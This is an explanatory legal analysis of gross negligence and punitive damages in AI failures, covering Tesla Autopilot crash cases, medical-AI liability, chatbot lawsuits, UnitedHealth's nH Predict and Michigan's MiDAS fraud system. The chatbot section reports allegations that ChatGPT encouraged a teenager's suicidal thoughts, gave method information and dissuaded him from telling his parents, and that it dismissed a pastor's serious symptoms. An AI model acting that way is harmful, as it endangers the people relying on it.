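English law still relies more on fault. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a panel of judges and lawyers, concluded in July 2026 that the Consumer Protection Act 1987 probably doesn't cover stand-alone AI software but may cover a smart fridge with AI in it. An English patient harmed by stand-alone diagnostic software would therefore probably have to prove negligence. The law firm Clyde & Co expects courts in such cases to look at whether the defendant tested the system adequately, built in safeguards, monitored the risks and could have foreseen the harm.

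Fault still matters in the EU, even with the directive. The directive imposes liability mainly on manufacturers, so a family complaining that a hospital manager ignored five reports would still have to sue the hospital under ordinary national law. It provides compensation but not punitive damages. It covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to property or data, but not lost liberty or lost income on their own. Someone who is jailed or loses benefits because of faulty software may therefore have no claim under the directive unless the experience also makes them ill.

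## Were Tesla's Autopilot failures gross negligence?

Autopilot is Tesla's package of driver aids. In 2019 it consisted mainly of a cruise control that kept its distance from the car ahead and Autosteer, which kept the car in its lane. The driver was supposed to watch the road and be ready to take over. Two fatal crashes with Autopilot switched on led to lawsuits in Florida, and the plaintiffs in both sought punitive damages under the same state law. In February 2025 a state appeal court blocked the claim for punitive damages in one case. In August 2025 a federal jury in the other case awarded $200 million in punitive damages.

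### The trailer on US 441

Early one morning, Jeremy Banner set his Model 3's cruise control to 69 mph (111 km/h), 14 mph over the limit, and switched on Autosteer. About ten seconds later he hit the trailer of a lorry that was crossing the highway after its driver had allegedly gone through a stop sign. The car went under the trailer, which sheared off the roof and killed Banner. Autopilot never braked, and the car detected no input on the steering wheel or pedals in the last eight seconds.

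Banner's estate sued Tesla and later asked to add a claim for punitive damages. The estate pointed to eight similar crashes, warnings from government investigators and public statements that allegedly exaggerated what the car could do. The trial judge allowed the claim, partly because Tesla let drivers use Autopilot on roads with cross traffic and checked their attention with a steering wheel sensor instead of a camera.

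Kuntz (2025), in *Tesla, Inc., A/K/A Tesla Florida, Inc. v. Kim Banner*, reversed that decision for a three-judge appeal court. He held that the estate had not shown that Tesla "knew, or reasonably should have known" that its driver aids were likely to kill or badly injure someone. The evidence indicated that Autopilot was "state-of-the-art" and met all industry and regulatory standards, and Tesla had repeatedly warned drivers against misusing it. Kuntz added that Tesla could not be liable for leaving out technology "that it did not advertise and that did not exist".

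That last reason applies better to a brake that recognises crossing trailers than to a limit on where Autopilot works, which Kuntz did not discuss separately. In the later case, Tesla acknowledged that one 2019 car, the Cadillac CT6, had such a limit.

### When gross negligence is not enough

Florida's statute allows punitive damages for "gross negligence", yet the Florida Supreme Court held in 1986 that "even gross negligence" was not enough. In that case, *Chrysler Corp. v. Wolmer*, a woman died when her car was hit from behind and its fuel tank exploded. The court rejected a $3 million punitive award because punitive damages required fault as serious as that needed for a manslaughter conviction.

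The contradiction comes partly from two definitions of "gross negligence". In 1986 the court used the term for a level of fault between ordinary negligence and "willful and wanton conduct". The statute, which took its present form in 1999, defines it more strictly, requiring conscious disregard or indifference. A company could be grossly negligent in the 1986 sense without meeting the statutory definition.

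Kuntz held that the manslaughter test had survived the 1999 change, because the Florida Supreme Court repeated it in 2016. He took the test's details from the standard jury instruction for manslaughter, which requires that the defendant knew or reasonably should have known of the danger, and that the conduct was "likely to cause death or great bodily injury".

The statute's definition of gross negligence does not contain the word "likely", so a jury could find a carmaker consciously indifferent to a danger that is very small on any single trip. Both the manslaughter test and the Texas test leave open whether a court should consider the risk of each use or the deaths expected across all uses, and Kuntz's opinion does not settle the question.

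### The crash on Card Sound Road

The second case began on 25 April 2019 in Key Largo. According to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), George McGee was using Autopilot in his Model S on a mostly unlit two-lane road. The cruise control would not exceed 45 mph there, so he pressed the accelerator and reached 62 mph (100 km/h) while the car kept steering. Then he dropped his phone and reached down for it.

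The road ended at a T-junction with a stop sign. The car detected the sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, but it neither sounded a warning nor braked. It ran through the junction and hit the Tahoe, which struck two people standing nearby. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and seriously injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

McGee admitted that if he had been looking, he would have had a clear view of the junction from at least 1,000 feet (305 metres), or 11 seconds away at that speed. Autopilot switched itself off and displayed an alert 1.65 seconds before the crash, when the car was about 46 metres from the Tahoe. At the braking rate used earlier for a dry road, the car needed about 77 metres to stop, so even a driver who reacted instantly to the alert could not have stopped in time.

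In three months McGee had 23 "strikeouts", in which Autopilot locks out a driver who has ignored repeated warnings to pay attention. He often got it back by pulling over and shifting into Park and back into Drive. On his last trip he had already had one strikeout and was one warning away from another. Tesla's systems recorded this, but the company did not give him more training or significantly restrict his use of Autopilot. The records are weaker evidence that Tesla knew about his inattention than a letter to a manager would be, because storing a driver's data does not prove that anyone looked at it. They do show that the lockout was a poor fallback, since McGee could cancel it by changing gear.

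### Recommendation H-17-41

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates crashes in the United States but can't order carmakers to change their products. After a fatal Tesla crash in 2016, it sent recommendations to Tesla and five other carmakers, but Tesla did not respond. One recommendation, H-17-41, asked the companies to make their cars limit automated control systems to "those conditions for which they were designed", known as the operational design domain. Another asked for better ways to sense whether the driver was paying attention.

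Tesla's manual described Autosteer as suitable only for highways and limited-access roads, but drivers could switch it on on other roads, including Card Sound Road. Alan Moore, an expert for the plaintiffs, wrote that Tesla had the technology to prevent this. The cruise control's 45 mph limit supports his claim, because it applied only on those other roads, so the car could already tell the two kinds of road apart.

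In June 2025 Judge Beth Bloom let the plaintiffs ask a jury for punitive damages. She reasoned that Tesla had refused to restrict Autopilot to suitable roads despite a warning and despite evidence that it could have done so. She concluded that a reasonable jury could find that Tesla had recklessly disregarded human life to develop its product and maximise profit. She also cited public statements in which Tesla had arguably misrepresented Autopilot's limits.

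Bloom quoted the same manslaughter standard that Kuntz had applied, so the two courts differed more about the evidence than about the law. She distinguished Banner's case because it concerned whether the estate could add the claim at all, and she thought the evidence was less developed at that stage. That case also appeared to lack evidence that Tesla knew of the danger, that other makers had avoided it or that Tesla could have fixed it.

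Some of these distinctions are weak. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a free-enterprise group that supports Tesla on appeal, points out that Banner's estate asked for punitive damages only after both sides had finished gathering evidence. The estate had also relied on NTSB warnings, so Tesla's knowledge was an issue in that case too. Tesla's ability to restrict Autopilot is a better reason to treat the cases differently, because Kuntz did not address it.

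### The verdict

The jury assigned 67% of the fault to McGee and 33% to Tesla. It valued the plaintiffs' losses at $129 million, with $70 million for Angulo's injuries and $59 million for Benavides Leon's death. Tesla's share came to about $42.6 million. The jury then added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone.

Under the statute, the jurors could award punitive damages only if clear and convincing evidence showed intentional misconduct or gross negligence. Tesla asked Bloom to instruct them that compliance with industry standards rules out punitive damages, but she declined. With that instruction, jurors who accepted that Autopilot met industry standards could not have awarded punitive damages, no matter how many warnings Tesla had ignored. In its motion to overturn the verdict, Tesla (2025) argued that Bloom's refusal alone justified a new trial.

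McGee's 67% share of the responsibility does not by itself clear Tesla of gross negligence. The percentages compare Tesla's responsibility with McGee's, but punitive damages depend on how bad Tesla's own conduct was. The Washington Legal Foundation argues instead that courts should not punish a manufacturer when someone else is mainly to blame.

### Three missing safeguards

The plaintiffs said that Autopilot lacked three safeguards. The figures for other cars come from Tesla's motion.

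| Missing safeguard | What Tesla had instead | Other cars that had it in 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Geofencing, which stops Autopilot from working on unsuitable roads | A warning in the manual | One, the Cadillac CT6; more than 70 models had driver aids |
| A camera that watches the driver | A check for hands on the wheel, with warnings and a lockout | Four |
| Warnings and automatic braking for hazards outside the car's lane | Warnings and braking for vehicles ahead in the same lane | None |

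Tesla relies heavily on industry custom. It says that guidance from SAE, the vehicle engineers' standards body, left drivers to decide where to use systems like Autopilot, and that the road safety regulator NHTSA had endorsed SAE's standards. Tesla also argues that the Cadillac is a poor comparison because it let drivers take their hands off the wheel. That difference explains why Cadillac needed geofencing more, but not why Tesla could not have used it.

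Following industry custom has never been a complete defence to ordinary negligence. In a 1932 case about tugs without working radios, Judge Hand held that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a useful device. Custom is a better defence to gross negligence, since a company that does what nearly all its competitors do is hard to portray as indifferent to human life. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) makes this argument for Tesla. The defence is much weaker once someone has told the company that the custom is dangerous. Even the Washington Legal Foundation cites a Florida federal ruling that compliance with industry standards counts against punitive damages but does not rule them out by itself.

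Tesla also argues that McGee overrode the car. He had his foot on the accelerator, and about a minute before the crash a message had told him that the cruise control would not brake. Moore conceded that geofencing would not have stopped McGee from speeding. Other drivers have run the same stop sign without Autopilot. Without Autosteer, McGee would have had to steer the car himself and might not have reached for the phone, but the plaintiffs' other main expert, Mary Cummings, admitted that nobody could know whether he would have.

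The plaintiffs answer that McGee was careless partly because he trusted Autopilot. He testified that he knew it was his job to stop at signs, but he also believed the car would help him avoid collisions and would stop for a parked car. Experiments on automation bias make this plausible. On appeal, the plaintiffs argue that the jury had enough evidence to find that McGee was misled and that defects in the car led to the crash (Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*).

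One of Tesla's points about override also helps the plaintiffs. Tesla says the car detected McGee's hands on the wheel continuously for the last 20 seconds. He was looking for his phone for part of that time, so the sensor registered him as attentive when he wasn't. A camera aimed at his face could have detected that he was looking away, although he might have ignored its warning as he had ignored others.

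Tesla and its supporters also object that the jury judged a 2019 car with hindsight. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce cites the three-point seat belt, which was a new invention in 1959 and a national requirement by 1968. Florida law tells juries to consider what was technically possible when the product was made. The objection is fair against using NHTSA's finding, five years after the crash, that Autopilot's checks on drivers were too weak, and against using Tesla's December 2023 recall. Bloom said the other evidence was enough without the recall. The hindsight objection does not apply to recommendation H-17-41, which Tesla had before it sold McGee the car.

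The argument about trade-offs is most convincing for automatic braking. A car that brakes for objects outside its lane will sometimes brake for nothing, and the car behind may hit it. No 2019 car had that feature, and Moore never firmly concluded that the emergency brake should have worked in this crash. For these reasons, braking is the weakest of the three alleged defects.

Geofencing has drawbacks too. Tesla says it would have taken a useful aid away from careful drivers and reduced the driving data it used to improve Autopilot. The plaintiffs argued that Tesla delayed fixing the problem so that it could collect more data and increase its profits. Both sides therefore accept that wider use gave Tesla more data, but disagree about whether collecting it justified the risk.

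The Chamber adds that a carmaker could have avoided this lawsuit by offering no driver aids, which might lead to more deaths if such aids prevent crashes. This would be a serious problem if the law demanded every possible safeguard. But Bloom allowed punitive damages mainly because Tesla had not restricted Autopilot to suitable roads. A company could avoid that criticism by limiting a driver aid to the roads named in its manual.

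### How far the warning went

Recommendation H-17-41 is evidence that the NTSB had told Tesla of the danger and offered a specific remedy two years before the crash. It would have been less useful to the plaintiffs if it had only advised Tesla to make Autopilot safer. The NTSB's separate recommendation about driver attention covered the second missing safeguard. Neither recommendation asked for braking outside the lane, so neither is evidence that Tesla ignored advice about that.

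The recommendation did not prove that geofencing would have saved Benavides Leon or that Tesla thought a death was likely. A company can study outside advice and reasonably disagree, and Tesla says that NHTSA eventually rejected the NTSB's recommendations. But NHTSA's letter dates from June 2020, more than a year after the crash, so Tesla could not have relied on it in 2019. Tesla also had not answered the NTSB, so it had no reply from the time to show that it had considered the advice and had reasons for rejecting it.

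The NTSB's warning was also harder to get before a jury than before a judge. According to Tesla, Bloom later excluded the NTSB's legal conclusions, opinions and findings about the probable cause of the 2016 crash. She also ruled that Tesla's marketing was irrelevant to punitive damages. The plaintiffs' case for punitive damages then rested on how Tesla had developed Autopilot and responded to earlier crashes. Bloom let the jurors treat those crashes as evidence of what Tesla knew, but told them not to infer that a defect had caused the crashes. The jury made no specific findings about Tesla's culpability, so nobody can tell how much the NTSB's warning contributed to the $200 million award.

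### The appeal

Bloom refused to overturn the verdict, the Greek newspaper ΤΑ ΝΕΑ reported in February 2026 (*Kαμπάνα σε Tesla*). Tesla then appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeal court that covers Florida (No. 26-10858). The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia have backed the company, according to the Chinese technology site 快科技 (*Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决*, 2026). So has a trade association of manufacturers, according to *Biz Group Urges 11th Circ. To Toss $243M Tesla Crash Verdict* (Kang, 2026). On 9 November 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict* (Curley, 2026) reported that Tesla was still urging the court to throw out the verdict.

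The decision in Banner's case may matter a great deal, because federal courts that apply Florida law normally follow the state's appeal courts unless there is good reason to think the Florida Supreme Court would disagree. Tesla adds that Banner's estate failed even to get permission to claim punitive damages, while the plaintiffs in the Card Sound Road case had to prove their claim by clear and convincing evidence. If the evidence in the two cases was essentially the same, Tesla should win on punitive damages. The Card Sound Road plaintiffs therefore need to show that they proved something more, and the best candidate is Tesla's ability to restrict Autopilot by road.

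The court could also keep the punitive damages but reduce them. Florida usually caps them at three times the compensatory damages. Bloom applied the cap to the full $129 million, which gives a ceiling of $387 million. Tesla argues that it should apply only to the company's own $42.6 million share, which gives about $127.7 million. It also argues that the US Constitution allows no more than $42.6 million in punitive damages. Accepting the first argument would cut Tesla's total bill from about $243 million to $170 million, and accepting the second would cut it to $85 million.

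## When is a medical AI failure gross negligence?

Tesla built Autopilot, sold it and kept collecting data from it, so the Florida plaintiffs had an obvious company to sue. When medical software fails, the fault may lie with the clinician who relied on it, the hospital that bought it, the insurer that used it to refuse payment, or the developer. Few courts have ruled on such claims. Hogan Lovells' *AI in health care pushes courts to redefine liability frameworks* finds no clear framework for claims against AI developers, and lawyers still reason largely from older medical cases.

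### Clinicians and hospitals in English law

The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce published its Legal Statement on Liability for AI Harms on 7 July 2026. The Ministry of Justice supports the taskforce, and the senior judge Sir Geoffrey Vos chairs it, according to Fountain Court's *Jacob Turner co-authors UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Legal Statement on AI Harms* (2026). Lavy, Munden and colleagues drafted the Statement, which covers unintentional harm.

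For doctors and hospitals, the Statement deals with ordinary negligence. Patients can win compensation in English civil courts without proving that the negligence was gross. The Statement does not bind courts (Mills & Reeve, *FutureProof*, 2026), but Mishcon de Reya expects judges to find it persuasive (*AI and liability*, 2026).

*Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* (Berz, 2026) explains the two cases that set the standard of care for English doctors. In *Bolam* (1957), a patient was severely injured during electroconvulsive therapy given without relaxant drugs or physical restraint. Doctors disagreed about these precautions, and the court found no negligence because a responsible body of medical opinion accepted what his doctors had done. In *Bolitho* (1997), a child died after doctors did not put a breathing tube in his airway. The defence won again, but the House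 of Lords held that an accepted practice must also have a logical basis.

*Bolam* would help a doctor who relied on a sepsis alert in the way many competent doctors do, but *Bolitho* would let a court reject the common practice if, for example, hospitals everywhere had switched the alert on without checking that it worked on their patients.

Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026) picks out two ways a clinician can be negligent: failing to understand a tool well enough and failing to oversee its output. Mills & Reeve give the taskforce's longer list, which includes failing to investigate a system beforehand and failing to make sure that someone has tested it for the task. A hospital could meet the testing requirement with its own staff, so the requirement is not a duty to hire outside auditors.

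A professional can also be negligent for not using AI. The taskforce's example is a radiologist who does not use a system that is highly effective at finding tumours and available at a reasonable cost. *Bolam* still applies, so the radiologist has a defence if a responsible body of radiologists would also have chosen not to use it, for a logical reason.

Hospitals also have a non-delegable duty, meaning one they cannot pass on to anyone else. An NHS trust, the public body that runs a group of hospitals, can't escape liability for a faulty diagnostic tool by blaming the developer. Mishcon de Reya add that the trust is likely to be liable even if it was not negligent in allowing the tool, though it can then try to recover the money from the developer. The duty makes compensation easier to get, but it does not help prove gross negligence, because the trust may have done nothing wrong itself.

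### When a doctor may or must rely on more accurate AI

Suppose software misses 4% of tumours in nine-tenths of patients and 20% in the remaining tenth, whose kind of disease was rare in its training data. If tumours are equally common in both groups, it misses 5.6% overall. A doctor who misses 10% in both groups does worse overall but misses half as many tumours in the smaller group.

Berz argues, partly for this reason, that better average accuracy alone cannot create a duty to use AI. Software that is more accurate than the average doctor may also be no more accurate than the particular doctor using it. In her view, a doctor may use a tool if it has regulatory approval, it suits the patient, and the patient knows about it when it plays a meaningful part in the diagnosis. The doctor is normally obliged to use it only if a body such as NICE, which advises the NHS on treatments, also recommends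 it and doctors can find out what data it was trained on and where it performs badly. A doctor who then declines to use it must give a good reason, such as a difference between the patient and those the tool was designed for, rather than general unease.

Berz adds that a doctor has to follow a particular answer only if the doctor can understand, in clinical terms, why the software gave it. If the answer conflicts with the patient's symptoms or blood tests, following it without further checks may itself be negligent.

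This condition about explanations is the hardest part of Berz's argument to defend. Explanations do not reliably help people catch a machine's errors, and Berz accepts that they can overwhelm a doctor. Doctors also prescribe drugs whose workings nobody fully understands, because trials have shown that they help. Berz replies that AI approval does not yet give the assurance that drug approval does. That is a good argument for better trials. But if a sepsis alert had passed such trials and a local test, a doctor who ignored it only because the screen gave no reasons would find that hard to justify.

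A doctor who follows a recommended tool, or overrides it for a stated reason, is unlikely to be grossly negligent even if the decision turns out to be wrong. But sending home a confused patient with a high fever and collapsing blood pressure because no alert appeared might be gross negligence.

### Sampson v. HeartWise

Developers often state in their contracts that the clinician makes the final decision. In August 2015 Joshua Sampson, who was 29, went to a clinic in Alabama for a heart check because his father had died of a congenital heart defect. The clinic used a screening programme of up to 31 tests from HeartWise, a Texas company. HeartWise staff entered the results into software that marked each one normal or abnormal. Sampson's heart ultrasound came back normal, and his mother testified that a nurse practitioner told him he was healthy. He died that October of a congenital heart condition.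 One of the clinic's doctors testified that nobody had interpreted the ultrasound film before Sampson died.

His widow sued HeartWise, the clinic and its two doctors. In *Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems Corporation, et al* (2023, Justia), the Alabama Supreme Court rejected her negligence claim against HeartWise because she had complained that someone interpreted the results carelessly, and interpreting them was the clinic's job. Her own cardiologist testified that he was not criticising HeartWise, because the programme suited people in their fifties and the clinic should not have used it on a man of 29.

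Hogan Lovells present the case as a sign that a contract can protect a developer, since the licence left interpretation and diagnosis to the clinic. But the widow did not allege in her complaint that HeartWise designed the programme carelessly, so the case is little help in judging a developer whose product is defective.

The court also revived her fraud claim against HeartWise. She alleged that the company had advertised a programme that could detect and prevent heart attacks, while HeartWise told the court that it offered only screening. One judge dissented on the fraud claim because Sampson had written on a clinic form that he heard about the programme from his sister. The court made no finding of fraud and sent the claim back to the trial court, along with the negligence claims against the clinic and the doctors.

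Alabama allows only punitive damages for a wrongful death, even if the negligence was ordinary, so the line between ordinary and gross negligence matters less to a bereaved family there than to one in Texas or Florida.

An English court might give less weight to a clause that leaves the decision to a doctor. *You could be liable for not using AI* (Mandagere, 2026) reports the taskforce's view that a developer may owe patients a duty if it knew, or should have known, that its software was likely to make harmful errors that radiologists would struggle to spot. Giving a doctor the final say does little to protect against errors the doctor cannot see. According to Pinsent Masons, the taskforce also thinks a developer is more likely to be liable the more its system does without human input. A&O Shearman's *AI liability* notes that supplying software updates could help show that a developer had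 taken on a duty of care.

### Chatbots with no clinician in between

A person who asks a chatbot for medical advice at home usually has no clinician to check the answer. In *Winters v. OpenAI*, filed in San Francisco on 21 July 2026, a pastor alleges that ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, told him he had a nervous system disorder and drew up a recovery plan. He says it repeatedly told him that his dizziness, unstable blood pressure and groin tenderness were not serious. In July 2025 he nearly died when a blood clot blocked an artery in his lungs. His doctors blamed the clot on long immobility from following the chatbot's advice, according to the complaint, which ArentFox Schiff's *AI in Health Care* summarises.

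No court has yet decided whether these allegations are true. Winters has brought eight claims, including defective design and failure to warn. One is against OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, personally. He wants punitive damages and a pause of ChatGPT Health until independent auditors have examined it. The court has grouped the case with other suits over ChatGPT.

To win punitive damages in California, Winters needs clear and convincing evidence of malice, oppression or fraud. Malice can include conscious disregard for people's safety, but gross negligence, which the state defines as an "extreme departure" from ordinary care, is not enough. His evidence that OpenAI was aware of the risk includes its system card, a document about the model's tests and risks. In it, OpenAI acknowledged before his injury that users might treat the model as human and rely on it too much emotionally.

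The card is evidence that OpenAI knew about misplaced trust in general, but it is much weaker evidence that the company knew its chatbot would explain away the signs of a blood clot. The warning Tesla received was more specific because it named a remedy. If publishing a risk were enough to prove conscious disregard, companies would also have a reason to disclose fewer risks. Internal reports of similar medical errors, if any exist, would help Winters more than the card does.

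OpenAI could argue that users often leave out symptoms, as members of the public did in the chatbot experiment described earlier. But Winters says he did report the tenderness, which can be a sign of a clot in a leg vein.

Other suits concern deaths after long conversations with chatbots. The first, *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, was over the death of 14-year-old Sewell Setzer III. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida refused to dismiss it on free-speech grounds at that early stage. Character Technologies, which runs Character.AI, and Google reportedly settled with five families in January 2026, so no court decided whether either company had been negligent.

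In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine sued OpenAI over his suicide at 16. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged his suicidal thoughts, gave him information about methods and dissuaded him from telling his parents. OpenAI responds that the chatbot advised him more than a hundred times to seek crisis help. Mandagere reports that the case was still going on in July 2026.

That answer is evidence that OpenAI had built in a safeguard, but also that the software detected the danger many times and continued the conversation. OpenAI has acknowledged that its safeguards can "degrade" in long conversations. If it knew this before Raine died and had a workable way to stop such conversations or bring in a person, the family's case for conscious disregard would be much stronger.

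### UnitedHealth's nH Predict

An insurer can harm a patient by refusing to pay for care. In November 2023 the families of two patients who had died sued UnitedHealth, the largest US health insurer, in a federal court in Minnesota. The case concerns nH Predict, software that estimates how long someone will need care after leaving hospital. The families allege that UnitedHealth used the estimates to cut off payment for nursing care that doctors considered necessary. UnitedHealth says the tool is only a guide and does not make coverage decisions.

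The complaint puts the software's error rate at 90%, based on the share of appeals that patients won. It also says that only about 0.2% of patients appeal. At those rates, 10,000 refusals would lead to 20 appeals and 18 reversals, and the other 9,980 refusals would go unexamined. People with strong cases may be more likely to appeal, so 90% is a poor estimate of the overall error rate. Still, an insurer that loses 18 of 20 appeals has good reason to check a random sample of the refusals that weren't appealed.

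In February 2025 the judge dismissed five of the seven claims, mainly because federal Medicare law overrides them. He let the families continue with the other two, which allege that UnitedHealth broke its contract and its duty of good faith under that contract. He did not decide whether the allegations were true. An insurer can break a contract without being grossly negligent, so the case may end without a ruling on gross negligence.

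### One missed sepsis alert in four versions

A woman is in hospital with an infection. Software scores every patient for sepsis and alerts the nurses when a score is high. Her score stays low, nobody checks her for sepsis for six hours, and she dies. In each version of this case, we assume that earlier treatment would probably have saved her, which her family would have to prove.

**An unforeseeable error.** The hospital tested the software on its own patients before using it and every quarter afterwards. A new medicine made the woman's blood test look normal, an effect nobody yet knew about. The hospital and the developer both took reasonable care, so neither was even ordinarily negligent. Mandagere reports the taskforce's similar view that a claim may fail if a reasonable programmer would have found the error hard to predict. In England the family might still rely on the hospital's non-delegable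 duty, but that would not make the hospital grossly negligent.

**An unvalidated tool.** The hospital switched the software on with the maker's settings and never compared its alerts with patients' diagnoses. A test on old records would have shown that the software missed two-thirds of sepsis cases, as the Michigan researchers found with Epic's first model. Using the software without checking it was probably ordinary negligence.

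Whether relying on the maker's figures was grossly negligent depends partly on when a hospital did so. A hospital that trusted them in 2019 could say it had no particular reason to doubt them. One that trusted them in 2026 would have to explain why it ignored years of published evidence that such tools can fail at a new site. Even then, a Texas court would need proof that someone at the hospital was actually aware of the danger. In New York, the hospital would resemble the alarm company that never inspected the fur dealer's premises.

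Missing records can count against whoever should have kept them. Berz cites an English case in which an employer had failed to measure noise as the law required, so the court judged the worker's evidence generously and the employer's sceptically. A court might treat a hospital the same way if it kept no record of its software's scores. This would help the family prove what the software did, but a missing record is poor evidence of what a manager knew. Once the relevant rules of the EU AI Act apply, hospitals must keep the logs of high-risk systems for at least six months, but many families take longer than that to sue.

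The woman was on beta blockers, common heart drugs that slow the pulse. Outside auditors had told the hospital's safety committee that the software misses most sepsis in patients on these drugs. They advised having nurses check these patients by hand, which would take two hours a day. The committee read the report but did nothing about the defect for eight months.

Suppose 1,000 patients a month take these drugs, the missing alerts delay treatment for five of them, and one in ten of those delays is fatal. Over eight months, about four people would die. The committee knew of the danger and had a cheap remedy, so this is probably gross negligence under most of the tests. Texas is less certain because it requires an extreme risk. Four expected deaths sound extreme, but each patient's risk is only 1 in 2,000.

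The committee could reasonably have left the software running, since it may have caught sepsis that nurses would have missed in other patients. Its serious mistake was to let the nurses keep treating a missing alert as reassurance. If the committee had told them to check patients on beta blockers and one nurse had forgotten, her lapse would probably have been ordinary negligence.

**A known defect concealed.** The developer found the beta-blocker problem in its own tests. To avoid losing a large contract, its managers removed the finding from the safety information for hospitals. This hospital had tested the software carefully, but on too few patients taking beta blockers to notice the problem.

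The concealment is strong evidence that the managers knew of the danger. It also made the danger worse, because hospitals could not work around a defect they did not know about. The developer was probably grossly negligent, and in New York it could not rely on a contract that limited its liability to a nominal sum. It might also face a fraud claim, as HeartWise did. The hospital may be blameless. If the developer had learned of the defect only after the woman died, hiding it could not have caused her death, although the cover-up could bring separate penalties.

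The table leaves out the unforeseeable error, which is not gross negligence under any of the tests. The other answers are only probable.

| Law | Hospital never tested the tool | Hospital left a known defect in place | Developer concealed a known defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas | No, without proof of awareness | Yes, if the risk was extreme | Yes, if the risk was extreme |
| Florida | Arguable, as indifference | Probably | Probably |
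| California | Arguable, if other hospitals test | Probably | Probably |
| New York (contract clauses) | Probably not | Probably | Very probably |
| England (manslaughter) | Very unlikely | Possible, if the risk of death was serious and obvious | Possible, on the same condition |
| Germany | Possible, if anyone would have seen the need to test | Probably | Probably, unless a court finds intent |

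### Emergency care

In some American states, patients harmed during emergency care must prove something worse than ordinary negligence to recover any compensation. Georgia requires clear and convincing evidence of gross negligence for emergency treatment in a hospital's emergency department. A similar Texas law requires "wilful and wanton" negligence, which the state's courts have treated as gross negligence. Both laws generally stop applying once the patient is stable.

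If the woman had died in a Georgia emergency department, her family would probably recover nothing from a hospital that had only failed to test its software. They would have a much better chance against the hospital whose committee ignored the auditors. They could also argue that buying and testing the software months earlier was office work, not emergency care. The hospital would reply that the claim is about how it treated an emergency patient.

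These laws protect healthcare providers, and a software developer usually isn't one. A family might win against the developer by proving ordinary negligence while an equally careless hospital pays nothing. But suing the developer can also fail, as in the Sampson case. Both sides agreed that HeartWise was not a healthcare provider under Alabama's medical liability law, and the court held that this counted against the widow because the carelessness she described was in medical care.

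## When is it gross negligence if AI costs someone their liberty or livelihood?

Georgia makes patients prove gross negligence only when the care was an emergency. Michigan has a similar rule for people suing nearly any of its public employees. Two failures of automated decisions in Michigan are well documented: the MiDAS system wrongly accused benefit claimants of fraud, and facial recognition searches led Detroit police to arrest the wrong people. The main rulings on both were about constitutional rights, because Michigan law restricts negligence claims so tightly.

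### Michigan's immunity rule

Under the Michigan Legislature's *Governmental Liability for Negligence*, people generally can't sue a government agency for careless harm. They can sue an employee who acted within their authority, but only for "gross negligence that is the proximate cause" of the harm. The statute defines gross negligence as recklessness that shows "a substantial lack of concern" about whether anyone gets hurt. The definition does not expressly require the employee to know of the danger.

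Knowledge of the danger still helps to prove gross negligence. In one Michigan case, a supervisor named Charron had a crew working among dead trees that he called "widow makers". Nobody gave the crew hard hats, and a falling tree killed one of them. Judge Shapiro wrote in a separate opinion that a jury could find this grossly negligent. A benefits manager who knew that software was producing false accusations, and could easily have had someone check them, would be in a similar position.

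The word "the" is a bigger obstacle, because the Michigan Supreme Court held in *Robinson v. City of Detroit* (2000) that "the proximate cause" means the single most immediate, efficient and direct cause. Suppose a policy chief approves a bad rule, a programmer codes it, a manager ignores complaints and a clerk orders the deduction from someone's wages. All four may have been careless, but at most one can be the most direct cause, and that might be the clerk, who knew the least.

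Judges have broader protection, so a Michigan judge who carelessly relied on a risk score such as COMPAS would be immune from a negligence claim. Patients at most public hospitals, by contrast, need to prove only ordinary negligence. Someone harmed by a public hospital's sepsis software is therefore better placed to sue than someone whose wages the state took because of its benefits software.

Supporters of immunity argue that officials who fear a lawsuit over every mistake will avoid necessary decisions, and that taxpayers ultimately pay. These are reasonable arguments for a high threshold of fault, but weaker ones for the rule about "the" proximate cause, which protects officials more when they share responsibility more widely.

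### How MiDAS treated silence as fraud

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using MiDAS in October 2013. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan said in *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC* that the system was "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence". It followed fixed rules called logic trees. When a person's claim didn't match an employer's records, MiDAS sent a questionnaire and gave the person 10 days to reply online or 14 by post. If the person didn't reply, it recorded intentional fraud. It did the same for some multiple-choice answers, even if the person indicated that any mistake was unintentional. MiDAS could not assess intent, which separates fraud from a mistake.

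Many of the accused had stopped claiming benefits and had little reason to check their online accounts. Patti Jo Cahoo's benefits ended in June 2013. The agency posted a questionnaire to her account in May 2014 and, having received no answer, demanded $34,475 a year later. Only $7,095 of this was for benefits, and the rest was a penalty. She admitted deleting some of the agency's emails and not reading its letters.

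The agency also used "income spreading" when it lacked weekly pay records. Suppose a woman earns $1,300 a week for five weeks, loses her job and claims benefits for the next eight. Income spreading divides her $6,500 in pay evenly over all 13 weeks, so she appears to have hidden $500 of income in each week she was out of work.

The agency accused people without first having a person look at the evidence. CSG, a consulting company the agency had hired, recommended that MiDAS only propose decisions for an examiner to review. But CSG also helped write the specification for a system that could decide cases "without staff intervention", and it advised the agency to change a culture in which staff were reluctant to find fraud.

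Staff who decided cases by hand used the same logic trees and could reach the same wrong answer, so adding a person would not have been enough by itself. Staff also needed to be free to reject the rule and to ask whether the claimant had received the questionnaire.

Appealing did not always help either. Grant Bauserman protested on time when the agency demanded $19,910. The agency took his tax refund anyway, then accepted three months later that he had done nothing wrong and returned the money. It would have avoided this by having someone check each case before taking people's money.

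### What officials knew about MiDAS

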